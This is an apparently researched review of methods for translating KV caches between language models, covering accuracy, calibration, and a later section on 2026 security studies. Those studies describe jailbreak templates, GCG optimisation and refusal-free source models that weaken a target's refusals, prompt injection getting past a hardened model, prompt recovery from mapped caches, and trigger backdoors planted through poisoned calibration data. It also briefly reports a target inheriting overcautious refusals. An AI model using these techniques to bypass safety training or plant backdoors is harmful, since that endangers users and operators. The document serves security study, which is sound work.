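The mapper of Heo and colleagues connects models of different sizes from one family. Its models share a tokenizer, and each pair has the same number of key-value heads and the same number of dimensions per head. The number of layers can differ, so the mapper also has to determine which source layers correspond to each target layer. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on the calibration data and remove the position encoding from their keys.
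2. Fit a simple linear regression from every source layer to every target layer, and record how much of the target's variance it explains.
3. For each target layer, select the k source layers with the highest scores.
4. Join the vectors from all heads in those layers, and fit one ridge map to the keys and another to the values of each target head.
5. When using the mapper, apply the target's position encoding to the mapped keys.

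The position encoding is a rotation. Before storing a key, the model rotates it by angles that depend on the token's position. A rotation has an exact inverse, so the mapper can remove it without losing information. If xₜ contains the selected source keys at position t without their rotations, the mapped key is

k̂ₜ = (xₜW + b)R(t),

where R(t) is the target's rotation for that position. Values carry no position encoding, so the mapper converts them directly.

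Fitting W without rotations lets the same map work at positions beyond the 1,024 in each calibration sequence. On short tests, a map fitted and used with the rotations left in did equally well. But removing the rotations without restoring them reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 78.1% to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Heo and colleagues used every fourth token of their 500 web-text sequences, about 128,000 tokens, and fitted a mapper for each pair of models in roughly an hour on eight GPUs. To map Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, they selected eight source layers for each target layer, so each map turns 8,192 numbers into 128. The full mapper contains 1,024 such maps and more than a billion weights.

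The measure of fit was R², the share of variance explained. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the target's total squared deviation from its mean. With one source layer, the mapper explained 56% of the variance in the target's keys and 32% in its values. Eight layers raised this to 79% and 65%, and all the source layers to 85% and 76%. These figures come from the data used to fit the mapper, so they don't measure how well it works on other text.

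### How much accuracy survives

Retention is the target's accuracy with a mapped cache divided by its accuracy under native inference. The table gives average retention over five tests, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Source to target | Average retention | MMLU, source alone | MMLU, mapped cache | MMLU, target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 75.4% | 72.7% | 82.2% |
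| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 64.4% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 64.4% | 24.7% | 77.3% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 73.0% | 25.3% | 77.3% |

Four pairs retained 73% to 98% of the target's accuracy, and two retained 42% to 44%. Even the low figures overstate the mapper's performance, because guessing on a four-option test scores 25%. After Heo and colleagues subtracted the score for guessing, the two weak pairs retained 11% and 15%.

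Retention also leaves out an unfavourable comparison with the source model. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all six mapped systems scored lower than the small source model working alone. The four stronger pairs beat their source models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, but by less than four percentage points.

Retention differed most between pairs on GSM8K, where it was 95.6% from Qwen3 14B to 32B, 18.2% for the Llama pair and under 4% for the two weak pairs. GSM8K is the only one of the five tests in which the target model writes out a solution. In the others, the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to given answers. An early error in a written solution can carry through every later step, which may explain why retention was lower in mathematics.

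### Where the error falls

A good fit on the calibration data did not guarantee high retention. The mappings from Llama 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3B to 8B had the same R² for keys, 0.84, and both retained over 90% on HellaSwag. From large to small, Ministral retained 93%, but Llama retained only 37%.

The attention formula shows how this can happen. If the mapper adds an error e to a key, the query's score for that key changes by q·e. Suppose q is (2, 0). An error of (0, 3) leaves the score unchanged, while an error of (0.5, 0) raises it by 1, although its squared length is only 1/36 as large. An error in a value is multiplied by aₜ before it reaches the output, so it matters little at a position that gets almost no attention. R² doesn't reflect these differences because it weights every coordinate equally.

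Heo and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine between the attention heads' outputs with the mapped cache and their outputs with the target's own cache. They averaged it over layers and heads for all six model pairs in both directions. This cosine correlated with HellaSwag retention at +0.57, while the R² of the keys correlated with it at −0.20. They concluded that retention is determined by where the error occurs, not by its size.

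Twelve results are too few to establish this firmly. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0 to 0.86. Even a correlation of 0.57 would mean that the cosine accounts for only about a third of the variation in retention. The cosine is still a more sensible measure than R² because it tracks what the target model uses, but an engineer can compute it only after fitting a mapper.

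As further evidence, Heo and colleagues replaced the ridge maps with small nonlinear networks (MLPs). HellaSwag retention rose from 68.0% to 92.3% for Ministral 3B to 14B and from 58.7% to 95.5% for 8B to 14B. The error moved away from the directions to which the target's queries respond, but it also became much smaller. For keys on HellaSwag text, R² rose from −7.81 to −0.19 in the first pair and from −3.22 to −0.14 in the second. (A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.) The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the error's location from that of its size.

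The mapping from Ministral 3B to 8B provides better support. Its R² for keys fell from 0.84 on the calibration data to −0.10 on HellaSwag text, yet it retained 93.3% of the target's accuracy, so much of the error must have had little effect on accuracy.

### The Ministral correction

Heo and colleagues took the negative values for the weak pairs to mean that a linear map fitted on web text did not extend to HellaSwag. In November 2026, Baser and colleagues instead traced the Ministral 8B-to-14B collapse to the handling of position encoding. They fitted the same kind of mapper on the same kind of web text and reapplied the target's rotations. The target then scored 68.4% on MMLU and 73.6% on GSM8K, compared with 72.2% and 88.0% natively. It retained about 95% and 84% of its native scores, whereas Heo and colleagues had found 33% and 2%.

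The original scores resemble those of the Qwen mapper that did not restore the rotations, with MMLU at chance level and GSM8K almost at zero in both cases. However, Baser and colleagues also rescaled the source features for Ministral, because the ridge fit was otherwise numerically unstable. They don't report an experiment that changes the position handling alone, so the rescaling may have contributed to the recovery.

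The correction weakens the evidence about error placement. Ministral 8B to 14B is one of the pairs behind the correlation of +0.57, and a position error would lower both the attention-output similarity and the retention. The other weak pair has the same target and may have the same fault, though Baser and colleagues did not test it. The nonlinear maps could also have improved results partly by compensating for wrong positions. In the corrected experiment, ridge and MLP maps scored within a point of each other on MMLU, but the MLP still led by 9.2 points on GSM8K.

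### Other designs

CacheBridge keeps NVIDIA's linear maps but gives each target head only one source head from each selected layer. For Qwen3 14B to 32B, this shrinks the mapper from 4,096 to 512 mebibytes. Qu and colleagues then adjust the value maps to reproduce the target's attention outputs on questions about 24 documents. Because the output Σ aₜvₜ is linear in the values, they can find the correction by least squares. With this correction, the smaller mapper retained 104.0% of native accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 98.8% for NVIDIA's design.

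KV-Lingo, by Castin and colleagues, goes a step further and fits the mapper to the target's predictions. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, describe and replicate the method. It starts with closed-form linear maps and then trains them to reduce

KL(p(· | C) ‖ p(· | Ĉ)),

where C is the target's own cache, Ĉ is the mapped one and p is the target's distribution over the next token. The divergence KL is zero when the two distributions are identical. This objective ignores errors that don't affect the target's predictions on the training text. In a conversation with several switches, KV-Lingo translates each segment once instead of repeatedly translating a cache that already contains translations.

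SwaT, short for "Swarm Telepathy", handles different tokenizers, unlike KV-Lingo and CacheBridge's main design. In *Swarm Telepathy*, Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) train a small transformer placed between two frozen models. It starts from the target's own embeddings of the text's tokens, uses attention to gather information from the source's cache, and outputs keys and values for the target. Character positions show which source tokens overlap which target tokens. The transformer is trained both to match the target's cache directly and to reduce a loss on the text that the target should produce. Average retention for ten pairs from different families ranged from 92% to 143%. A figure above 100% means that the target did better with the mapped cache than natively, most clearly when an 8-billion-parameter source served a 3-billion-parameter target.

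*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) instead combines two models' caches through a trained network, so that one model can use what the other has computed. As *Think Before You Speak* (2026) points out, both models must first read the text, so the target saves no prefill. But the target keeps its own representation of the text, which the other mappers replace entirely.

Baser and colleagues fitted four kinds of mapper on the same web text, so the mappers can be compared more directly than in the developers' own tests. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

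| Mapper | Qwen3, 14B to 32B | Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3, 8B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (native inference) | 92.0% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Ridge | 79.2% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MLP | 84.0% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| CacheBridge | 82.4% | 59.6% | 78.8% |
| SwaT | 84.0% | 42.8% | 86.0% |

No design was best in every case. SwaT came within two points of native accuracy on Ministral but lost more than half of that accuracy on Llama. MMLU scores differed much less between mappers, by 1.4 points for Qwen and Ministral and 5.4 for Llama.

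All these mappers assume that the cache consists of a key and a value for each token. Kvedaras and Rasymas examined seven families of open models and found that, within a year, all but Meta's had moved their newest model away from that format. Some of the new models store a compressed vector for each token, and some have layers that keep a single fixed-size state for the whole text. A mapped cache can preserve the general content of a text but lose its exact words. In one pair of models with these newer formats, the target could retrieve an exact detail from a long text only 9% of the time after mapping. This rose to 99% when the researchers also recovered the identity of each token from the source's cache and gave it to the mapper.

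### Directions missing from the calibration data

Ridge regression suppresses directions in which the calibration data hardly vary. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this could mean for a model's refusals. Suppose that one coordinate of the target's key should equal w* times r, where r is the source's activation along some direction, and that r is uncorrelated with the source's other activations. Let s be the sum of r² over all calibration tokens. Ridge then learns the weight

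w = w* · s/(s + λ).

Let r be high for harmful requests, and let the true weight be w* = 3 and λ = 0.01. If the calibration text never activates r, then s = 0 and the learned weight w is 0, so r does not make the mapped key differ between harmful and harmless requests. If s = 0.01, the mapper learns a weight of 1.5, half the true weight. If s = 1, it learns 2.97, or 99% of the true weight.

With such a small λ, ridge regression suppresses only directions that are almost absent. A single token with r = 1 would be enough to learn this weight well, but in real data the token's key would also contain variation that r does not explain, and a weight estimated from one example would absorb it. In practice, the weight could therefore be either missing or badly estimated.

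Measures of fit would hardly reveal either problem. If a mapper with an R² of 0.80 loses only a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance in the target's keys, its R² falls to 0.79, even if the target's refusals depend entirely on that direction. If the direction is absent from the calibration data, losing it doesn't change the measured fit.

The illustration shows that a mapper with a high R² can still lose refusals in this way, but not whether real mappers do. Heo and colleagues measured only accuracy, but Baser and colleagues later found that mapping can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

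### Maps fitted on unrelated text

Some maps work on text unlike the data used to fit them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps between the final-layer representations of different models. In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier on a target model's text embeddings, then gave it mapped embeddings from a source model. They fitted the map on general text from Wikipedia and film reviews, with no examples of the classifier's task. The table shows the range of accuracy across three pairs of models.

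| Task | Map from unrelated text | With 128 task examples added | Target's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 58–66% | 81–87% | 95–97% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 45–64% | 49–73% | 62–78% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 54–80% | 94–97% | 99% |
| AG News (news topics) | 71–86% | 88–89% | 92–93% |

Maps fitted on unrelated text retained 54% to 103% of the target's accuracy, averaging about 74%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between the two spaces is largely independent of the task. The average supports this, but the range is wide, and 128 relevant examples removed most of the loss on DBpedia. Those examples evidently supplied directions that the general text covered poorly.

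This finding applies to final layers, and Gorbett and Jana's own experiments suggest it may not hold for earlier ones. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and used the target model's output head to answer MMLU questions. Accuracy was 0% up to three quarters of the way through the network, but at the last layer it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They infer that the models share the geometry of their outputs but not their internal reasoning.

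Linear maps might still work in the middle of a network, despite the zeros. An output head takes final-layer vectors as input, so it may be unable to decode a middle-layer vector even from its own model, and Gorbett and Jana report no test of this. Cache mappers convert every layer for use by the target's own attention, and the better ones retain most of the accuracy. However, they have mainly succeeded within a model family, and Qwen and Llama come from different developers and have different tokenizers. In text generation between larger models, the share of tokens that matched exactly was strongly correlated with quality (0.90 over 23 pairs).

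For cache mappers, the most direct evidence is an experiment in which Heo and colleagues changed only the calibration text. They fitted three versions of the map from Qwen3 14B to 32B, one each on educational web text, Wikipedia and programming exercises, and tested each on seven benchmarks. On average, the Wikipedia version retained 99.4% of the web-text version's accuracy, and the programming version retained 95.9%. MMLU scores were practically identical for all three.

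The loss was larger than average on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell from 69.0% when the mapper was calibrated on web text to 62.3% when it was calibrated on programming exercises. Since guessing gives 50%, the mapper lost about a third of its accuracy above chance. Ordinary prose thus seems adequate for calibrating a mapper that will be used on short multiple-choice questions, at least for the pair with the best fit. Heo and colleagues did not repeat the test on other pairs or on written solutions, and they note that it provides little evidence about a mapper calibrated only on medicine or law.

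Matching the calibration data to the intended use doesn't always help with written solutions. Baser and colleagues also fitted their mappers on chat conversations, which have the same format as their tests. On Llama, this raised MMLU accuracy by about three points for all four designs. GSM8K accuracy rose from 42.8% to 74.8% with SwaT but fell from 66.4% to 45.6% with ridge. The ridge comparison is less clear because the chat version also used twice as many source layers.

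SwaT shows the most surprising transfer beyond the calibration data. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained it only on English text, but it could pass information about images from a vision-language model to a text-only model. The text-only model did better with the mapped cache than with a written summary from the source model. On short questions, however, average retention fell from about 101% on benchmarks from the training domains to 92% on the others.

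An input's length can also put it outside a mapper's calibration data. Qu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's design on 64 questions about documents of roughly 9,000 to 16,000 tokens, many times longer than the calibration sequences, and it retained 60.6% of native performance. On 64 exam questions with fewer than 430 tokens of context, the mapped cache scored 79.7%, compared with 56.3% for native inference. The tests also differed in subject and format, so they don't establish that length caused the loss, but results from short tests can't be assumed to hold for long conversations, where mapping would save the most time.

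## Attacks through a mapped cache, 2026

Several studies in 2026 attacked caches passed between copies of the same model, a setup that needs no mapper. They show how much control a cache can give an attacker over the model that receives it.

### Caches shared by copies of one model

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, studied a team of four agents, all running Qwen3 4B, that sent each other caches instead of text. They ran the team on school mathematics problems with and without misleading text, and recorded how the caches differed when the text led to a wrong answer. They then added the main direction of that difference to a cache during a run without misleading text. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to an average of 47.2% when they altered both keys and values, and to 65.5% when they altered only keys. Altering only values did not lower accuracy on average.

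Random directions of the same strength did less damage, and the attack kept 92% of its effect on new problems. But these averages come from the most damaging settings found in a search. Across all valid settings that altered both keys and values, median accuracy was 81.0%. The attacker must also be able to read and change caches inside the system.

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), the attacker controls one of several specialists. Each specialist holds part of the evidence and sends a coordinator a short visible statement along with a cache. With unaltered caches, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer to 32.3% of 65 problems. It got none right when the attacker replaced part of one specialist's cache with random vectors. Reversing the sign of the same vectors did no harm, so a large change is not always destructive. A checker that read only the visible statements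 raised accuracy only to 15.4%, because the statements still looked plausible.

An attacker may not need to modify the cache directly. The keys and values of a passage depend on the text before it, yet some serving systems reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage recurs, even for other users. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, exploited this by placing their own text before an innocuous passage when the system computed the passage's cache. The attack then influenced answers to later users whose input contained only the innocuous passage, with an average success rate of 94%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar influence that remains in the cache after the system discards reasoning the model itself wrote.

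### The design of *Latent-in-the-Middle*

Baser and colleagues tested what happens when a mapper connects two different models. They used the same three pairs of models and four types of mapper (ridge, MLP, CacheBridge and SwaT) as in their accuracy tests. They fitted each mapper once on web text and once on chat conversations, which gives 24 settings.

In each setting, the source model reads the whole prompt except its last token. The mapper converts the resulting cache, and the target processes the last token and writes the answer. The prompt format and the way the target chooses each word are the same as under native inference, so any difference comes from the cache.

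The main test was HarmBench, a set of 240 harmful requests with a classifier that labels answers as harmful or not. Baser and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, whose 313 requests are more direct. When the target models read the requests themselves, they already gave harmful answers to between 19% and 30% of the HarmBench requests, but to at most 2.2% of those in StrongREJECT.

The significance test uses only the requests on which the two paths led to different verdicts. Suppose there were ten such requests, and nine of them got a harmful answer only through the handoff. If the handoff had no effect, each of the ten would be equally likely to get its harmful answer through either path. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one would then be 2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰, or about 2%.

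A second language model judged all the answers again. It agreed with the classifier on 91.2% of them and supported 782 of the 797 most clearly significant comparisons. Baser and colleagues used 100 hand-labelled answers to calibrate this second judge, but they did not hand-label a sample of the answers that passed through a mapper. Their results also come from a single study of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and do not show how larger commercial models would behave.

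### Harmful requests without an attack

Baser and colleagues began with plain harmful requests and an unaltered source. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully on its own, then the range of percentage-point changes in the target's rate across the four mapper types.

| Source to target | Target alone | Source alone | Mappers fitted on web text | Mappers fitted on chat |
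|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 18.8% | 23.3% | −7.5 to +4.6 | +6.2 to +12.5 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 30.0% | 24.6% | −15.8 to +13.3 | −7.9 to +16.7 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 25.0% | 28.8% | +5.8 to +12.1 | +2.5 to +24.6 |

The rate rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change. The largest rise, 24.6 points, occurred when SwaT, fitted on chat, connected the Ministral models.

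In seven of the 13 settings, the rate was also significantly higher than that of the source alone, so weaker refusals inherited from the source would not fully explain it. With the Ministral models and SwaT, the rate was 49.6%, compared with 25.0% for the target alone and 28.8% for the source alone. These seven results are the study's best evidence that a translator can create a weakness that neither model has by itself.

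Another possibility is that the small model agrees to some harmful requests but answers them too poorly for the classifier to count the answers as harmful. If the larger model inherited that willingness and wrote better answers, the joined system could score higher for harmfulness than either model alone, even if the mapper weakened nothing. A gap of 21 points over the source seems large for this explanation, but the experiment does not exclude it.

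Lost capability is a weaker explanation. A model with a garbled cache might answer harmful requests because it no longer processes them properly, and every mapper lowered the target's accuracy on MMLU. But across the 24 settings, the rank correlation between accuracy lost on GSM8K and the rise in harmful answers was −0.40. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0, so there is no sign that less accurate mappers are more dangerous. The Ministral setting with the largest rise scored 90.4% on GSM8K, slightly above the native 88.0%, so choosing a mapper for this pair by GSM8K score would have selected the least safe one.

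Four of the eight Llama mappers made the target significantly safer. With ridge fitted on web text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 30.0% to 14.2%, well below that of either model alone. With these four mappers, the target refused 4.8% to 7.2% of safe requests, compared with 6.8% natively, so it had not started refusing everything. Some of the apparent safety could be lost ability, because these mappers also lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 15 to 43 points, and a harmful answer counts only if it is competent. Only two of the four improvements persisted when the target's words were sampled with some randomness instead of always being the most probable ones.

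### Jailbreak templates

A jailbreak template is a ready-made text into which a user inserts a request. Baser and colleagues tried ten published templates on the 159 HarmBench requests that need no accompanying document. The attacker in this test knows nothing about the models or the mapper and optimises nothing.

In 93 of the 240 combinations of template and setting, the model gave harmful answers significantly more often than it did natively with the same template. After correcting for testing ten templates at a time, 79 remained significant. The largest increases were 57.2 points on Qwen, 69.2 on Llama and 52.8 on Ministral, all with SwaT fitted on chat. One role-play template succeeded on 26.4% of requests against Qwen3 32B alone and on 54.7% through the ridge mapper fitted on web text.

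No template produced a significant gain for Llama with ridge or CacheBridge, or for Qwen with SwaT, all fitted on web text. In these three settings, plain requests also succeeded less often after mapping. Safety training seems to have made the targets resistant to templates they read themselves, but this resistance often failed when another model read the template. The baseline in these tests is the target alone, so the gains combine any weakness of the source with any effect of the mapper.

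### Switching back and forth

An attacker who can make a system change models during a session can have the same cache mapped repeatedly. To simulate this, Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests and passed the cache back and forth between models up to six times before one answered. They compared each result with the same model's result when it read the request directly.

Switching significantly raised the rate of harmful answers in 16 settings, by up to 38.8 percentage points. The increase was significant with all eight mappers for Ministral, but with only four for Qwen and four for Llama. In the chain of ridge mappers fitted on chat for Qwen, the rate rose from 20–22.5% to 36–39% over two to five switches, while MMLU accuracy stayed between 66% and 74%.

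MMLU is a lenient check here because it scores only one token. In nine of the 16 settings, the largest rise came after three or more switches, by which point GSM8K accuracy had fallen significantly in every chain. Capability loss is therefore harder to rule out for repeated switching than for a single handoff. The models also wrote nothing between switches, whereas they would in an ordinary conversation. Text that each model computes for itself might restore some of its usual behaviour, or give the next mapper more to distort.

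### A source without refusals

The most consistent attack replaced the source model with a public copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and left the mapper and the target unchanged.

This raised the rate of harmful answers in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 points on HarmBench and 16.0 to 64.9 on StrongREJECT. One altered copy of Qwen3 14B answered 187 HarmBench requests that Qwen3 32B refused on its own. When the 32B model received that copy's cache, it answered 123 of them. With the cache of a copy from another publisher, it answered 69 of 145 such requests.

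The target thus acquired between half and two thirds of the source's additional compliance in these examples. Baser and colleagues also measured the target's activation along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. On a scale where harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 1, harmful requests scored 0.71 or 0.72 when the target processed them directly. With the cache of an altered source, they scored between 0.20 and 0.41. This agrees with the algebra for linear models, in which an accurate translator also passes on changes to the source's representation.

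The attack matters because a developer may rely on the larger model to refuse harmful requests, although the altered source already answers them on its own. Qwen3 32B still scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on GSM8K under this attack, not far below its scores with an unaltered source, so an ordinary capability test would be unlikely to expose the substitution. The attacker used only a ready-made altered copy, but one with full control of the source could write any vectors into the cache, as in the attacks on copies of one model.

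### Attacks optimised through the mapper

The last jailbreak attacker has the weights of the source, the mapper and the target. Baser and colleagues used GCG, a published method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply when appended to a harmful request. They ran it separately against the target alone and through the entire chain, using 40 requests that were refused on both paths without such a string.

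Ordinary GCG succeeded on 65.0% of requests against Qwen, 37.5% against Llama and 42.5% against Ministral. Optimising through SwaT fitted on chat raised these figures to 90.0%, 92.5% and 90.0%. Optimising through the chain was significantly more successful than ordinary GCG in 11 of the 24 settings. It was less successful in four, but never significantly.

Ridge, MLP and CacheBridge changed the success rate on Qwen by no more than 7.5 points in either direction, which is three requests out of 40. A sample of 40 is too small to detect modest differences. The 92.5% success rate on Llama has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 97%, but the rise from 37.5% is still much too large to be chance.

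Access to the mapper's weights may not be the main reason for the high success rates. With the same SwaT mappers, the best template gained more than 50 points on every target without optimisation. A target that is generally less resistant to a mapped cache would be easier to attack by either method.

### Other pairs of models

The attacks also work when the source is the larger model. Baser and colleagues reversed all three model pairs and found significantly more harmful answers to plain requests in 15 of 24 settings. A source without refusals again succeeded in all 24, raising the rate of harmful answers by 20.8 to 59.2 points.

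SwaT, Alabdulkareem and colleagues' mapper, can also connect models from different families. Baser and colleagues fitted two SwaT mappers for each of three such pairs, one on web text and one on chat. Plain requests produced significantly more harmful answers with four of the six mappers, and repeated switching did so with all six. One template's success rate rose from 14.5% to 87.4%.

The largest rise in harmful answers to plain requests, 32.9 points, was between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with the mapper fitted on web text. That mapper also reduced the target's GSM8K accuracy from 87.6% to 30.0%, so the cache was badly damaged. The chat version kept accuracy at 71.6% and still raised harmful answers by 21.2 points. The web-text mappers into Qwen3 4B and Ministral 3 14B left HarmBench results unchanged, even when the source model had no refusals, although StrongREJECT results worsened with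 that source.

### Calibration on chat

A developer who plans to use a mapper in a chat system would naturally fit it on chats, but this often made attacks stronger. There are 12 comparisons between the two kinds of calibration data, one for each combination of mapper type and model pair. Chat data gave the larger gain from templates in ten comparisons, the larger gain from switching in ten, and the larger change for plain requests in eight. It made no consistent difference for a source without refusals or for optimised attacks.

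The chat-fitted ridge mappers for Qwen and Llama also used twice as many source layers, which could have confounded the comparison. Baser and colleagues therefore varied chat fitting and the number of source layers separately for the Qwen ridge mapper. The table shows how often a role-play template succeeded.

| Source layers per target layer | Fitted on web text | Fitted on chat |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 74.8% |
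| 16 | 54.1% | 81.8% |

Changing the calibration data had about five times the effect of doubling the layers. This may be because most of the calibration chats show an assistant answering a request, and few show a refusal. The mapper would then reproduce the vectors that lead to an answer more accurately than those that lead to a refusal, much as ridge regression loses directions that hardly vary in the calibration data. Baser and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

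Ministral was the main exception. Chat calibration weakened both the attack through an altered source and the optimised attack for three of its four mapper types. Ministral's chat format adds the same default system prompt to every conversation, so all the chat calibration sequences contained that prompt.

### Prompt injection and the model that reads

The tests of indirect prompt injection targeted Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose prompt format has a separate role for untrusted data, such as documents. It was trained to ignore any instructions in that role. Llama 3.2 3B, which has no such training, read both the user's task and the document, and its cache was then passed through one of the eight Llama mappers.

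Baser and colleagues used two tests. In AlpacaFarm, 208 tasks each contained a planted instruction to produce a fixed, harmless phrase, in eight variants. In TaskTracker, each of 3,000 questions was about a paragraph that had an unrelated task hidden in it. The table shows how often the model that answered carried out the planted instruction.

| Model that reads | Mapper | Model that answers | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
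|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened 8B | None | Hardened 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary 8B | None | Ordinary 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary 3B | None | Ordinary 3B | 42.7% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary 8B | None | Hardened 8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary 3B | Four fitted on web text | Hardened 8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Ordinary 3B | Four fitted on chat | Hardened 8B | 1.9–44.2% | 10.6–20.1% |

The study's main comparison is the rise on AlpacaFarm from 0.4% to 44.2%, with SwaT fitted on chat. The control in the fourth row explains most of this rise. The hardened model began as a copy of the ordinary 8B model, so it can use that model's cache directly. When it did so without a mapper, it carried out 31.9% of the planted instructions, nearly as many as the ordinary model did alone. Its scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to normal.

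The defence therefore depends mostly on how the hardened model encodes the document as it reads. If another model reads the document instead, its cache lacks that encoding, and even a perfect mapper could not supply it. All four mappers fitted on web text gave lower rates than the control with no mapper.

Even the 44.2% is only slightly above the 42.7% for the 3B model working alone, so these results do not show that the mapper adds a vulnerability to the one the reading model already has. With the MLP fitted on chat, the target refused the user's whole request in 46% to 69% of cases for one kind of injection, so that mapper's low figure of 1.9% is not a sign of resistance.

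The evidence that the mapper has an effect is better when the ordinary 8B model answers. With SwaT fitted on chat, that model carried out 54.0% of the AlpacaFarm instructions. This was worse than either model alone, since the 8B model carried out 34.7% when it read the document itself and the 3B model carried out 42.7%. On TaskTracker, the same combination scored 26.4%, only slightly above the ordinary 8B model's 24.8%, so the effect may be specific to AlpacaFarm.

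Baser and colleagues fitted these mappers for the ordinary 8B model and reused them for the hardened one. A mapper fitted for the hardened model, with untrusted documents in its calibration data, might preserve more of the defence, but the control gives little reason to expect that refitting would be enough. Baser and colleagues also suggest that a main model could read the user's task directly and accept a mapped cache only for the document, but existing mappers transfer the whole context at once.

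Kvedaras and Rasymas give separate evidence that a target can inherit behaviour from the source model that reads the input. In their transfers between two Qwen models of the same shape, the target matched its native quality except that it refused in 6% of cases, which they attribute to the source. These refusals were overcautious, which suggests that a handoff can pass on a source's refusals as well as its compliance.

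### Recovering the prompt

A mapped cache is not confidential, even though it is a large array of numbers that no person can read. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) had already examined ways to reconstruct a user's input from an ordinary cache. One method inverts the calculation that produced the keys and values, and works mainly on the first layer.

The first layer is exposed because its keys and values at each position depend only on the token there and the position encoding. Baser and colleagues tested an observer who sees only mapped caches and has the target's public weights. The observer compares each first-layer vector with the vectors the target would compute for every token in its vocabulary. They used 500 invented private records, such as medical forms, each with ten fields.

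When the ridge mapper for Qwen was fitted on web text, the observer recovered 94.6% of the tokens and every field of all 500 records. All the Qwen and Ministral mappers exposed at least 94.5% of tokens. The Llama mappers were less accurate in the first layer and exposed 79.4% to 94.1%, which was enough to recover names and diagnoses but not most long numbers. Trained classifiers also recovered 51% to 86% of tokens from deeper layers of the mapped Qwen caches, so leaving out the first layer would not solve the problem.

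Baser and colleagues conclude that any useful mapper will leak, because it must reproduce first-layer vectors that identify the tokens. Kvedaras and Rasymas used the same property to improve exact recall by decoding tokens from the source's cache. The leak endangers any system that treats caches as less sensitive than the conversations they came from, though it adds no danger compared with sending plain text, which an observer could read directly.

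### Poisoned calibration data

Baser and colleagues also tested whether a supplier of calibration data could plant a backdoor in a mapper. They note that commercial services already fit mappers on data from their customers. In the experiment, the attacker left the source and target models unchanged and added calibration examples that taught the mapper to convert caches normally unless a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When the trigger appeared, the mapped cache resembled that of a model that does not refuse requests.

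With the trigger present, poisoning the ridge mapper for Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20.8% to between 38.3% and 49.2%, depending on how heavily the added examples were weighted. The measured fit fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall. Without the trigger, the poisoned mapper led to harmful answers for about 13% of requests, compared with 22.1% for the clean one. The poisoned mapper would therefore have looked safer than the clean one in a safety test without the trigger.

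Backdoors worked in ridge and MLP mappers for all three families. With the trigger, the rate of harmful answers was 46.7% to 77.1%, compared with 10.0% to 38.3% for clean mappers. For five of the six SwaT mappers, the rate was 72.9% to 96.2%. CacheBridge was the most resistant because each of its maps takes few inputs, so it could not learn the added examples without also changing how it converted ordinary text. In several settings, the poisoning lowered CacheBridge's GSM8K score by at least 24 points, which an operator would probably notice.

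The attacker does not need to know what else is in a ridge mapper's calibration data, because each added example contributes its own terms to XᵀX and XᵀY.

### Capability lost over repeated mappings

Repeatedly mapping a cache harms the target even if nobody sends a harmful request. If each mapping keeps a fraction f of the information along some direction, m mappings keep fᵐ of it. For example, if each ridge mapper in a chain of six halved the strength of a direction, that direction would retain 1/64 of its original strength.

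Baser and colleagues passed ordinary questions back and forth through the same chains they had used for switching. After three or more mappings, GSM8K accuracy was significantly lower in all 24 chains. After six, it had fallen by 28.0 to 92.4 points and was at most 10% in 16 of the chains. An attacker who could trigger enough switches could therefore make a system useless without changing any text.

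Some common checks would miss this damage. After three mappings with either CacheBridge mapper for Qwen, GSM8K accuracy fell from about 91% to 8.0%, while MMLU accuracy was still 71.2%. The model also kept answering instead of refusing, so a monitor that counted refusals would not have detected the problem.

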